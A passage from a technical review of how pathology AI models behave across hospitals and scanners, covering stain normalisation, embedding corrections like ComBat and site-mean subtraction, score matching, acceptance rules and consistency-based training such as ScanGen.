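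$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(d_{JS}(Y) - d_{JS}(Z)\bigr)^2.$$

The condition means that the labels differ between sites at least as much as the embeddings do. When it fails, the theorem gives no lower limit. For prevalences of 50% and 10% and identical embeddings, the bound is 0.073, far below the 0.40 from the direct argument. In the example with the shifted numbers, half the cases are positive at each site, so the bound is 0. The true sum there is 1, so a low bound does not show that the true sum is low.

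Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to align three collections of handwritten or photographed digits, each with different proportions of the ten digits. Accuracy on the target collection rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source collection kept rising. The theory predicts this pattern, but the experiment does not rule out other kinds of overtraining.

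### Matching within each class

An obvious fix is to align cancer slides with cancer slides and benign slides with benign slides. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) uses this approach and calls full alignment "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. Aligning by class addresses differences in prevalence, but patients can also differ within a class.

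*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) gives a small numerical example that can be restated in terms of hospitals. Suppose tissue is cancerous if its true malignancy score is above 0, and a scanner adds a fixed offset to the score it records.

| | Scanner offset | True score, cancer | True score, benign | Recorded score, cancer | Recorded score, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
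| Hospital 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Hospital 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Hospital 3 (new) | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

Hospital 2 has milder tumours but a larger offset, and these cancel out, so the recorded scores have the same distribution within each class at both training hospitals. A threshold of 1.5 classifies every case there correctly. At hospital 3, the same threshold misses three quarters of the cancers.

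Rescanning one slide would have exposed the problem, because its recorded score would differ by 1 between the first two scanners. This is the argument for requiring the same output for the same case. Mahajan and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data in which they knew the stable feature. A penalty that pulled together cases with the same value of that feature gave 78% accuracy at the new site, compared with 58% for ordinary training and 53% to 65% for methods that matched distributions or arbitrary cases of the same class.

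### What it costs to give one case one answer

Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be two recordings of one case. Requiring $f(x_A) = f(x_B)$ for every case leaves the mix of cases free. A perfect head meets the requirement with 50% positive results at the cancer centre and 10% at the clinic. (A site that corrects probabilities for local prevalence changes them on purpose, so the comparison has to use the scores from before that correction.)

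Requiring the same output for two recordings of a sample does lower accuracy if one recording has lost information that the other keeps. Suppose two hospitals scan the same 100 tumours, one at 20× magnification and the other at 40×. Eighty tumours are easy to classify at either magnification. The other 20, half of them positive, depend on detail in the cell nuclei that only the 40× scan shows. The best model gets all 100 right at 40×. At 20× it has to guess on the 20 difficult tumours and gets about 90 right, so the two hospitals agree on about 90. A model forced to give both scans the same output can only use information that both contain. Agreement rises to 100%, but accuracy at the 40× hospital falls to about 90% and accuracy at the 20× hospital doesn't improve.

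Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, prove a general version of this result. If features that vary between sites add information about the label, then the best predictor that uses both stable and varying features outperforms any predictor limited to stable features at every site. But the best use of the varying features may differ between sites, so a single head trained elsewhere won't necessarily perform as well.

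The loss from scanning at 20× depends on the task. In Stockholm, the 20× scanner mainly affected tumour grading. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* compared 20× and 40× scans of the same specimens for predicting a lung cancer mutation. Before any correction, the scores' coefficient of variation was 0.12 to 0.17 between magnifications, compared with 0.32 to 0.45 between scanners. Part of this gap arises because the spread across two scans tends to be smaller than the spread across six. Magnification seems to have mattered less than the make of scanner in that study, although score variation cannot show which scan gave the more accurate result.

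The other cost comes from training. A developer can add a consistency penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}$$

Here $\lambda_c$ is the weight of the penalty and is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in the error bound. *SCORPION* varied this weight for a network that outlines cancer and the surrounding tissue. Consistency and task performance both improved as the weight rose to 0.3. Beyond that, consistency kept rising but task performance fell, which the paper attributes to trivial predictions that are the same for every version of an image. The paper recommends a weight between 0.3 and 0.5, even though task performance peaked at 0.3.

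A network that gives every slide the same embedding and score is perfectly consistent but useless, so consistency should never be scored alone. A moderately weighted consistency penalty does not necessarily reduce accuracy. In eight comparisons with and without such a penalty, *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* reports a higher AUC with the penalty in seven and a drop of 0.006 in the other.

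### Are accurate models less robust to staining?

If consistency and accuracy generally conflicted, the most accurate models would tend to vary most between sites. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* with 306 models for microsatellite instability, the DNA repair defect that MSIntuit screens for. They trained 300 heads, 100 for each of three frozen encoders, on colorectal cancer slides from TCGA, varying the random seed, the data split and the hospitals included. The other six were already public. All 306 then classified slides from 738 patients in SurGen, a separate collection.

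H&E is the standard stain, made of haematoxylin, which colours nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours most other tissue pink. Each dye absorbs light, and the absorptions add up on a logarithmic scale, so software can split a pixel's colour $I$ into a contribution from each:

$$-\log\frac{I}{I_0} \approx i_H s_H + i_E s_E + i_R s_R$$

$I_0$ is the brightness of empty glass, $s_H$ and $s_E$ are the colours of the two dyes, and $i_H$ and $i_E$ are their amounts in that pixel. The last term is whatever the dyes do not explain. To simulate another laboratory, the group changed either the amounts or the colours and then reconstructed the pixel, without changing the tissue structure. They took the new values from PLISM, a collection of tissue stained under 13 conditions and imaged on many devices. The four simulations were weak staining, strong staining, dyes of similar colour and dyes of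 distinct colour.

The study defines robustness as the highest AUC minus the lowest across the original slides and the four simulations, so a lower value means a more robust model. AUC on the original slides ranged from 0.769 to 0.911, and the robustness value ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. The correlation between the two was −0.28 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.17), meaning that models with a higher AUC varied slightly less. The paper calls this a weak inverse correlation between robustness and performance, which is easy to misread as a trade-off. The correlation accounts for about 8% of the variation, and it differed by encoder. It was −0.51 for heads on UNI2-h, −0.36 for Virchow2 and −0.14 for H-Optimus-1, though the last could be chance.

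AUC alone is thus a poor way to find a robust model, but a buyer can find one that is both accurate and robust. Ten models had an AUC above 0.90 and a range below 0.03. Seven of them used UNI2-h, with ranges of only 0.009 to 0.013. The AUC limit excluded more than three quarters of the heads on each encoder.

The result comes from comparing models that differ by chance and design, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer trains one model to be more consistent, the case in which *SCORPION* found a loss of accuracy. The simulations also leave out sharpness, compression and tissue preparation. As Schoenpflug and colleagues acknowledge, AUC can stay stable while the scores shift, as in the eight-slide example.

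### An acceptance rule

A rule for approving a model at several sites needs separate limits on performance, agreement and score shift. The limits and results below are invented. A real clinic has to set its own limits before anyone sees the results, based on how a missed case or a changed result would affect a patient.

| Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Performance | At every site, AUC no more than 0.02 below the current model's |
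| Agreement | For every pair of scanners, kappa of at least 0.80 |
| Score shift | For every pair of scanners, an average shift of no more than 0.20 times the spread between patients |

The first requirement is a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the clinic will accept. Each limit has to hold across the whole 95% confidence interval, so a small test with a wide interval fails even if its average meets the limit.

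Suppose a laboratory scans 400 specimens, half of them positive, on scanners A and B at 40× and on scanner C at 20×. It compares its current model with two new versions, one trained with a light consistency penalty and the other with a heavy one.

| | Current model | Light penalty | Heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on A, B and C | 0.90, 0.89, 0.86 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.88 | 0.87, 0.87, 0.87 |
| Largest AUC loss (95% interval for the change) | – | None (−0.013 to 0.013) | 0.03 on A (−0.045 to −0.015) |
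| Kappa, worst pair | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.77) | 0.87 (0.82 to 0.92) | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.98) |
| Score shift, worst pair | 0.45 (0.41 to 0.49) | 0.12 (0.08 to 0.16) | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) |
| Decision | Fails on agreement and shift | Passes | Fails on performance |

The heavy penalty gives the best agreement, and its average AUC over the three scanners is only 0.013 below the current model's. But AUC at scanner A falls by 0.03, because the model now performs about as well on 40× scans as on 20× scans. Only the limit applied to each site separately detects this drop.

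A margin relative to the current model is not enough if that model is poor, so the rule also needs a minimum level of performance for each site. A clinic that acts on a fixed threshold should also apply the margin to sensitivity and specificity, which takes more specimens. If two equally good versions give different results for 5% of positive cases, testing 200 positive specimens leaves the difference in sensitivity uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way. Showing that the difference is within a 2-point margin would take at least 480 positive specimens.

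Agreement between human readers is a starting point for setting the minimum agreement, such as the weighted kappa of 0.80 between pathologists in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*. That level is lenient for two scans of the same tissue, because two pathologists may disagree about the tissue itself.

When resampling specimens to compute the intervals, the analyst keeps both models' outputs for each specimen together. Measuring agreement and score shift requires every site to scan the same set of slides, and measuring performance also requires data from each hospital's own patients, with labels.

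The rule in the example has nine tests, with one performance test for each of the three scanners and one agreement test and one shift test for each of the three pairs. A model that truly breaks one limit passes that test at most about 2.5% of the time, and adding more tests doesn't improve its chances. But more tests do make a good model more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 95% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it passes all nine only 63% of the time. Tests on the same specimens are not independent, so the real figure would be higher, but each added site is still a reason to scan more specimens. The report to the clinic should name the worst site and the worst pair, with their intervals and numbers of specimens, because the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be below the true value.

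## Correcting images, embeddings and scores without retraining

When a model fails an acceptance test on one scanner, the laboratory can sometimes fix the problem without retraining the encoder or head. It can correct the image before encoding, the embedding before it reaches the head, or the score before applying the threshold. Some of these corrections use only the image. Others require the site's identity and a batch of its unlabelled cases, or scans of the same slides on two devices.

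### Recolouring the image

Stain normalisation changes the colours of a tile to match a reference, such as slides from the training hospital. It needs no labels, site identity or paired scans. Reinhard and colleagues designed one of the two most common methods in 2001 for ordinary photographs, and Macenko and colleagues designed the other in 2009 for stained tissue.

Reinhard's method has four steps:

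1. Convert each pixel from red, green and blue to one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Calculate the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of each channel over the tile.
3. Replace each value $c$ in a channel with $c' = m_{\text{ref}} + s_{\text{ref}}\,(c - m)/s$.
4. Convert the result back to red, green and blue.

If a tile has a mean brightness of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the reference has 70 and 15, a pixel with brightness 50 becomes 55. The calculation ignores what the tile shows, so a tile full of dark nuclei and a tile of pale connective tissue end up with the same average colour, although they should look different. Calculating the mean and standard deviation over a whole slide instead of a single tile reduces this problem.

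Macenko's method uses the rule behind the staining simulations of Schoenpflug and colleagues, that the absorptions of the two dyes add up on a logarithmic scale:

1. Convert each pixel to its absorption in the three colour channels, and discard pixels that are almost transparent.
2. Treat each remaining pixel as a point in three dimensions and find the plane that fits the points best. Mixtures of two dyes lie close to a plane.
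3. Measure each pixel's angle within that plane. Pixels with almost pure haematoxylin lie at one end of the range and pixels with almost pure eosin at the other, so the 1st and 99th percentiles give the colours of the two dyes.
4. Calculate how much of each dye every pixel contains, and rescale the amounts to match the reference.
5. Rebuild the image from those amounts and the reference's dye colours.

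Step 3 can go wrong on a tile with very few nuclei, because the most extreme pixels may then contain little haematoxylin.

Neither method changes sharpness, compression or section thickness, so an encoder can still identify the site from them. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tested both methods with nine encoders. On lung tumours from five TCGA sites, a linear probe identified a patch's site with over 90% accuracy for most encoders, and accuracy still exceeded 80% after normalisation. On lymph nodes from two Dutch hospitals, it stayed above 97%. Nearest-neighbour probes lost more accuracy, which suggests that normalisation removes the most prominent part of the site signature and leaves subtler parts.

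The same group also tested whether normalisation prevents shortcuts. They trained linear heads to recognise cancer on 30,000 lymph-node patches and varied how strongly the hospital predicted the label. In the most extreme training set, all cancer patches came from one hospital and all normal patches from the other. The test set reversed this pairing, so a head that relied on the hospital would be wrong every time. Without normalisation, accuracy fell from above 90% with balanced training data to below 50%, worse than guessing, with the most extreme set. Normalisation raised accuracy for the unbalanced sets, but accuracy for the most extreme one remained below 50%.

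Macenko's method appears to protect better than Reinhard's. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) reports a similar test on the same lymph-node collection. When hospital and label coincided completely, several encoders had an AUC near zero after Reinhard normalisation, meaning that the head ranked the cancer patch below the normal one in almost every pair.

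### Normalisation can lower accuracy

Most training data are less distorted than in these tests, so normalisation helps less. In *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer*, Schwarzmann, Stöhr and colleagues (2026) trained heads to predict four molecular subtypes of endometrial cancer, plus a class for non-tumour tissue. The training data came from 657 patients in two public collections. The external cohort was 289 routine cases from Erlangen, which the group scanned on two devices. They trained ten models for each set-up, with and without Macenko normalisation, and averaged the AUC over classes and models.

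| Encoder | Original colours | After Macenko normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| CTransPath | 0.753 | 0.701 |
| UNI | 0.761 | 0.688 |

These figures combine both scanners, but the loss was about as large on each one. One sentence in the paper states the opposite for CTransPath, which conflicts with the paper's own AUCs. Because the group retrained the heads on normalised images, a mismatch between training and test colours cannot explain the loss. The study did not test other explanations, but normalisation may have removed colour differences that carry information about the tumour, or produced colours that were rare in the encoders' pretraining data.

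There was also little difference in AUC between the scanners for normalisation to correct. Without it, UNI's average AUC was 0.751 on one scanner and 0.755 on the other. As the Stockholm study showed, similar AUCs do not guarantee that a patient gets the same result on both scanners, so normalisation might still have improved consistency. But a laboratory using it would lose 0.05 to 0.07 of AUC.

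The PathoROB results in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* look more favourable. Correcting images and embeddings reduced diagnostic errors but did not eliminate them. PathoROB's heads were trained on data in which the hospital predicted the diagnosis, so weakening the site signature removed a cause of error. The Erlangen test instead measured ordinary performance at a new hospital, where any tissue information lost in the correction directly reduces performance. Normalisation is therefore easier to justify when hospital and diagnosis are known to be linked in the training data.

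### ComBat: correcting each site's average and spread

If a laboratory corrects the images, it has to run the encoder again on every recoloured tile. Correcting the embeddings instead takes almost no computing time. It can also remove effects other than colour, as long as they shift embeddings in a regular way.

ComBat, a method from gene-expression research, treats each number in the embedding separately. Let $x_{is}$ be that number for case $i$ at site $s$. ComBat assumes that the site adds a shift $\gamma_s$ (location) and multiplies the remaining variation by $\delta_s$ (scale), and it reverses both:

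$$x^*_{is} = \frac{x_{is} - m_i - \gamma_s}{\delta_s} + m_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the value expected for the case, based on the overall average and any listed characteristics, such as age. If the expected value is 2 and a site adds 0.6 and doubles the spread, a recorded 3.6 becomes (3.6 − 2 − 0.6)/2 + 2, or 2.5. Estimates of $\gamma_s$ and $\delta_s$ are unreliable for a site with few cases, so ComBat pulls them towards values typical of the whole embedding.

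ComBat requires the site's identity and a batch of cases from that site. It preserves biological differences only if the analyst lists them. The most important one is the diagnosis, which is unknown for a new patient because the model is meant to predict it.

Results with foundation models are mixed. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* tested ComBat on 48 combinations of six pathology encoders, four data sets and two ways of combining tiles. A score that covers both accuracy and robustness to site shortcuts fell in 34 combinations and rose in 14, with an average change of −0.63 percentage points. This is less favourable than PathoROB's overall finding, perhaps partly because PathoROB scored single patches and this study scored whole slides. On the brain scans that Tao and colleagues examined, ComBat left diagnostic accuracy essentially unchanged.

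Another option is to fit the correction with class labels. In *fmMAP* (2026), Nguyen and Ho transform embeddings so that patches of the same tissue type lie close together. The robustness index rose for all eight encoders they tested, partly because the method pulls together the same-class neighbours that the index counts. The more useful result is the improvement in tissue classification, to more than 96% balanced accuracy on public data sets.

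### Subtracting each hospital's average

A simpler correction drops the scale and the listed characteristics from ComBat and only subtracts the site's average embedding:

$$\tilde x = x - \mu_s$$

Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, using 5,036 stomach slides from five Korean hospitals. Two hospitals scanned at 40× and three at 20×. The task was to separate cancer from normal tissue. They held out each hospital in turn, trained on the other four, and calculated each hospital's $\mu_s$ over all tiles from its slides, without using labels.

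Subtraction removed much of the site signature. A 15-nearest-neighbour classifier identified a slide's hospital with 91% accuracy before subtraction and 71% after. Always guessing the largest hospital would have been 52% accurate. Subtraction had a small effect on diagnosis. The table shows the AUC averaged over the five held-out hospitals and the change in AUC when all 5,036 slides are ranked together.

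| Method for combining tiles | AUC before | AUC after | Change in pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.827 | 0.836 | −0.008 |
| Maximum of each feature | 0.843 | 0.851 | +0.004 |
| The group's graph-based model | 0.820 | 0.827 | +0.004 |
| ACMIL (several attention branches) | 0.839 | 0.837 | No gain |

After correction for multiple tests, only the improvement with maximum pooling was statistically significant. Repeating one training run of the graph-based model with the same seed could change its AUC by about 0.007, as much as subtraction did.

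The pooled AUC measures consistency better than the average of five separate AUCs, which depends only on how slides rank within each hospital. The pooled AUC also compares a cancer slide from one hospital with a normal slide from another, so it drops if one hospital's scores are generally higher. Subtraction is meant to remove such offsets, yet pooled AUC barely rose, and it fell with attention pooling. One hospital supplied 52% of the slides, so the pooled figure mostly reflects that hospital.

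More elaborate corrections did not help. CORAL, which also matches the correlations between features, gave the graph-based model an AUC of 0.814, below the 0.820 without any correction. Whitening, which removes each site's correlations, made the hospital harder to identify than subtraction did, but gave an AUC of 0.825. Subtracting the average of each slide instead of each hospital lowered the AUC to 0.817, presumably because a slide's average contains much of the information about whether the slide shows cancer.

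### Are ten unlabelled slides enough?

Vanchhay and colleagues conclude that a new hospital can start with ten unlabelled slides. When they estimated $\mu_s$ from ten slides instead of all of them, the average AUC changed by less than 0.001.

But another of their results weakens this conclusion. In a stricter test, they used no data from the new hospital and instead subtracted the average of the four training hospitals' means. This lowered the AUC by only 0.0019, from 0.8374 to 0.8355. The new hospital's own average may hardly matter, which would explain why a rough estimate of it works as well as a precise one.

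AUC is also the wrong measure of whether ten slides suffice, because with a linear head, a shift shared by all of a hospital's embeddings leaves its AUC unchanged. Other heads are not fully linear, but such a shift still changes their ranking of slides much less than the number above a threshold. A hospital can test whether ten slides are enough by comparing sensitivity and specificity at its fixed threshold, using several different sets of ten.

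### How subtraction can create a difference

As with the blood cells, a site's average embedding also depends on its mix of cases. Suppose one feature is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, and the scanner has no effect on it. If half the cases at hospital A and a tenth of those at hospital B are tumours, the feature averages 0.5 at A and 0.1 at B.

| | Tumour | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals, before subtraction | 1 | 0 |
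| Hospital A, after subtraction | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hospital B, after subtraction | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Before the correction, a tumour has the same value at both hospitals. Afterwards, its value is 0.5 at A and 0.9 at B, so the correction has created a difference between the sites.

A threshold of 0, halfway between the classes at A, still separates these exact values at B, but real features overlap. If values vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 on the uncorrected feature classifies 95% of normal cases correctly at both hospitals. After subtraction, the threshold of 0 still classifies 95% of normal cases correctly at A but only 63% at B. Among 100 cases at B, 90 of them normal, subtraction raises the number of false alarms from about 4 to 33.

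Subtracting the averages removes the entire difference between the classes if all tumours come from A and all normal cases from B, as in the most extreme training set that Kömen and colleagues used. The averages are 1 and 0, so both classes have the value 0 after subtraction. ComBat has the same weakness unless the analyst can supply the diagnosis, and even then it cannot separate the effects of hospital and diagnosis when they coincide completely.

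In the Korean data, the share of cancer slides ranged from 29% to 49% across the five hospitals. The hospital with 49% was 18 percentage points above the other four combined, so its patients as well as its scanner probably shifted its average. The shift due to patients should be smaller than 18% of the distance between cancer and normal tissue, because cancer slides also contain normal tiles.

There are two ways to avoid the problem without labels. One is Class-Balanced Re-standardization, which Sharma and Tapadiva tested. In the example, if its provisional predictions were right, the average would be 0.5 at both hospitals, and tumours would keep the same value at each. The other is to scan the same slides on both devices and average the differences between the scans. Both sets of scans come from the same patients, so the case mix cancels out, and in the example the estimated shift is correctly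 zero.

### Learning scanner shifts from rescans

In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) use paired scans to develop SLIDERULER, a correction that, once developed, needs only one scan of each slide. They built it with the SCORPION collection, which has ten regions from each of 48 slides, and used a Leica scanner as the reference.

The training scans first show which directions in the embedding change with the scanner. To find them, Hou and Huang subtract each region's average over the scanners and keep up to 16 main directions of what remains. The correction of a new region then works as follows:

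1. Take the other nine regions on the same slide as controls.
2. For each control, find the eight most similar regions among the Leica training scans, ignoring the directions that change with the scanner.
3. Measure how far the control lies from the average of those eight along the scanner directions, and take the median over the nine controls.
4. Convert this median into a predicted shift for the new region, using a regression fitted on the paired scans.
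5. Subtract the predicted shift from the region's embedding.

At a hospital, the method needs neither the scanner's identity nor a batch of other slides. Hou and Huang tested it with two encoders, Prost40M and DistillPath, on slides held out of training. In half of the tests, they also excluded the scanner from training. The table shows how much each method reduced the average distance between a region's embedding and that of the same region on the Leica scanner.

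| Method | Prost40M, known scanner | Prost40M, new scanner | DistillPath, known scanner | DistillPath, new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the scanner's average shift | 39% | 15% | 21% | 10% |
| Regression from the embedding alone | 48% | 29% | 18% | 12% |
| SLIDERULER | 39% | 26% | 21% | 16% |

The first method, a simple subtraction, did as well as SLIDERULER on known scanners. It did much worse on new scanners because it has to use the average shift of the known ones. The regression did best on average with Prost40M, but on new scanners it noticeably increased the distance for 20% of the regions, compared with 3% for SLIDERULER.

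Hou and Huang tested how much the correction depends on the individual slide by replacing the nine controls with regions from another slide on the same scanner. The correction became slightly worse in every setting, but same-slide controls accounted for only 6% to 9% of the total reduction in distance, so most of what SLIDERULER corrects is common to all slides from a scanner.

The correction also moves the reference scanner's embeddings, which should stay fixed. A second version penalises this movement and reduces it by 48% to 84%, while keeping 80% to 93% of the gain in alignment.

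Hou and Huang tested the effect on diagnosis only in simulated data, into which they had built the scanner shifts themselves. With a prediction head that was sensitive to the scanner, the share of cases whose grade changed fell from 57% to 16% after correction. For prostate biopsies, they planned to use benign glands and connective tissue as controls so that tumours would not influence the correction, but even with dense sampling, only 58 of 105 scans had enough of both. A smaller distance between scans is promising, but a laboratory still has to check whether its own results agree more often.

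### Matching the distribution of scores

The last place to intervene is after the head. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, align the scores from a new scanner with those from a reference scanner. They collect scores from unlabelled cases on both, work out each score's percentile on the new scanner, and replace it with the score at the same percentile on the reference:

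$$s^* = F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\bigl(F_{\text{new}}(s)\bigr)$$

$F$ gives the share of cases that score at or below a given value. In the first example with ten slides, the fourth-highest score was 0.45 on scanner B and 0.65 on scanner A, so the method changes 0.45 to 0.65. It restores all of scanner A's scores because the two scanners ranked the slides identically. In practice the two sets contain different patients, so the match is approximate.

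The group trained a conventional network, not a foundation model, to detect breast cancer in mammograms. They chose the threshold at which sensitivity equalled specificity on images from a Hologic scanner, then tested the model on images from three other manufacturers' scanners. The table shows Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

| New scanner | Before matching | After matching |
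|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE Healthcare | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Matching improved this index only on the Giotto scanner. On the other two, it brought sensitivity and specificity closer together again but did not improve their sum. This can still help a screening programme that approved a model for its sensitivity and wants to keep that sensitivity. About 250 unlabelled cases from the new scanner were enough for the matching.

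Matching also gives the new scanner's scores the reference's calibration, including any errors in it. In one comparison, the expected calibration error fell from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the reference's 0.13. Matching does not change how cases are ranked, so AUC stays the same.

The method assumes that disease is about equally common at both sites, as it was in the mammograms, where 1.8% to 2.5% of images were positive. The assumption would fail for the cancer centre and the screening clinic in the earlier example, where matching the clinic's scores to the centre's would produce at least 40 false alarms per 100 slides. If the prevalence at a new site is known, Roschewitz and colleagues suggest resampling the reference cases to the same proportion before matching. They advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear.

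### Choosing a correction

| Correction | Needed to correct a new site | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stain normalisation | The images and a reference | Loss of useful colour information |
| ComBat or subtraction of the site average | Site identity and unlabelled cases | Different case mix |
| Subtraction of the average shift between rescans | Scanner identity and paired scans | A shift that varies with the tissue |
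| SLIDERULER | One scan, after training on paired scans | Untested effect on diagnoses |
| Score matching | Site identity and about 250 unlabelled cases | Different prevalence |

A laboratory that can rescan a few dozen slides should do that first, because the result narrows the choice of correction. If the model's scores rank the slides in nearly the same order on both scanners but are lower on one, correcting the scores is enough, and changing the images or embeddings would only add risk. The laboratory can fit the correction to the paired scores, which avoids the assumption about prevalence.

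If the order of the scores also changes, adjusting the scores can't restore it, and the next option is to correct the embeddings. Correcting for the average shift between the paired scans is sensible to try first, because it did as well as SLIDERULER on known scanners and is much simpler. SLIDERULER is more relevant to a company whose customers use scanners the company has never tested.

To detect a difference in staining, which rescanning cannot reveal, the laboratory can have neighbouring sections stained at both sites, or try stain normalisation and compare the results with those from the original colours. Without paired material, site averages and score matching are reasonable only if the sites have similar patients, which a hospital can check roughly from its past diagnoses.

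Each candidate, including no correction, should go through the same acceptance test on slides not used to fit it. The uncorrected model belongs in the comparison because it had the higher AUC with both encoders in the Erlangen results.

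## Training a model to give the same answer across sites

All the corrections described so far leave the trained model unchanged. A developer who can retrain part of the model can instead train it for consistency by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. This term can penalise different outputs for two versions of the same case, move the embeddings of scans of the same tissue closer together and those of different tissues further apart, or penalise embeddings from which the site can be identified.

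### Penalising a changed answer

*SCORPION* introduces SimCons, a training method that needs labelled images but no paired scans. For each training image $x$, software makes a second version $\tilde x$ with the same tissue in different colours. The model $F$ processes both, and SimCons adds the consistency penalty described earlier, $\lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}(F(x), F(\tilde x))$, to the task loss.

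The group trained a network to outline cancer and the surrounding tissue, using 4,027 image patches from a private collection scanned on a Leica and a 3DHistech scanner. They used the five-scanner SCORPION images only to test consistency, and three of those scanners were new to the network. The table shows results for one of their three colour-changing methods, which transfers broad colour and brightness patterns from one training image to another.

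| Training | Overlap between scanners, average | Overlap, worst pair | Overlap with manual outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colour changes | 84.9% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Colour changes | 88.1% | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Colour changes and consistency penalty | 90.3% | 85.4% | 82.1% |

Changing the colours accounts for more than half of the gain in consistency and requires no new loss. The penalty adds to that gain and also brings the outlines closer to the manual ones. But the images with manual outlines came from the two training scanners, so the experiment doesn't show whether accuracy improved on the other three. The network was also conventional, not a foundation model.

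Only the task loss discourages a network from drawing the same outline on every image, which is why too large a weight $\lambda_c$ lowered task performance in the results described earlier. A developer who adapts an encoder without labels has no task loss and needs another way to prevent this collapse.

### Pulling scans together and pushing patients apart

Contrastive losses prevent collapse by also comparing different cases. ScanGen, the method proposed in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, uses three embeddings at a time: specimen $m$ on scanners A and B, and another specimen $n$ on scanner A. With $d$ for cosine distance, the loss is

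$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ScanGen}} = (1-\alpha)\,d(m_A, m_B)^2 + \alpha\,\max\bigl(0,\; r - d(m_A, n_A)\bigr)^2.$$

The first term pulls the two scans of one specimen together, and the second pushes the two specimens apart until their distance reaches $r$. The group found 0.12 to 0.21 suitable for $\alpha$ and 0.9 to 1.1 suitable for $r$.

If $\alpha = 0.15$ and $r = 1$, and the two scans are 0.3 apart and the two specimens 0.5 apart, the loss is 0.85 × 0.09 + 0.15 × 0.25, or 0.114. If the network collapsed and gave every image the same embedding, the first term would fall to zero but the second would rise to 0.15, increasing the total loss to 0.15.

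The second loss term pushes apart two specimens from the same scanner, so the network has to distinguish them by tissue rather than by scanner signature. But the term does not account for diagnosis, so it also pushes apart specimens from patients with the same mutation. ScanGen therefore trains with a task loss at the same time.

ScanGen keeps the encoder frozen. It trains the aggregator, the classifier and a three-layer projection network between the encoder and the aggregator to predict mutations in EGFR, a gene that matters for lung cancer treatment. The group used 1,144 public slides for the task loss and 54 specimens from their own collection of 323, each scanned on six devices, for the contrastive loss. The contrastive loss requires a record of which scans show the same specimen, but not of whether the specimen has a mutation. Of the remaining specimens, 45 were used for tuning and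 224 for testing.

The comparison models had the same projection network, trained with the task loss alone, so the extra layers cannot explain the differences in the table. CoV is the coefficient of variation of a specimen's scores.

| Encoder | AUC | CoV across six scanners | CoV between 20× and 40× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 → 0.768 | 0.389 → 0.121 (−69%) | 0.158 → 0.053 |
| Virchow | 0.744 → 0.758 | 0.443 → 0.206 (−53%) | 0.125 → 0.077 |
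| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 → 0.835 | 0.324 → 0.215 (−34%) | 0.117 → 0.108 |
| UNI | 0.733 → 0.744 | 0.401 → 0.318 (−21%) | 0.116 → 0.089 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.736 → 0.770 | 0.450 → 0.414 (−8%) | 0.174 → 0.193 |

Scores became more consistent across scanners for every encoder, but the benefit varied widely. Prov-GigaPath gained little, and its scores became less consistent between magnifications. A lower CoV doesn't necessarily mean that fewer patients get a different result, because the CoV also depends on how far the scores lie from zero. The paper doesn't report how many results changed.

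AUC rose by between 0.011 and 0.034. If half of the 224 specimens had the mutation, an AUC near 0.75 would be uncertain by about 0.06 either way. Comparing two models on the same specimens is more precise, but without confidence intervals, the smaller gains could be due to chance. The results suggest that ScanGen caused no large loss of accuracy.

The group also tried ScanGen with four ways of combining tiles, all on H-Optimus-0. The CoV fell by 11% to 33%, and AUC rose with three of the aggregators but fell from 0.834 to 0.828 with DS-MIL. Replacing a simple average of the tiles with attention, which requires no paired scans, lowered the CoV from 0.324 to 0.251, about two thirds of the reduction that ScanGen achieved with the simple average. Developers should therefore compare aggregators before collecting paired scans.

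### Adapting the encoder itself

With ScanGen, a laboratory has to train a separate projection for each task. SPECTRA, described in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, changes the encoder once for all tasks and uses no diagnoses.

Updating every weight of a large encoder is expensive, so SPECTRA trains low-rank adapters (LoRA). For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted version is

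$$W' = W + BA,$$

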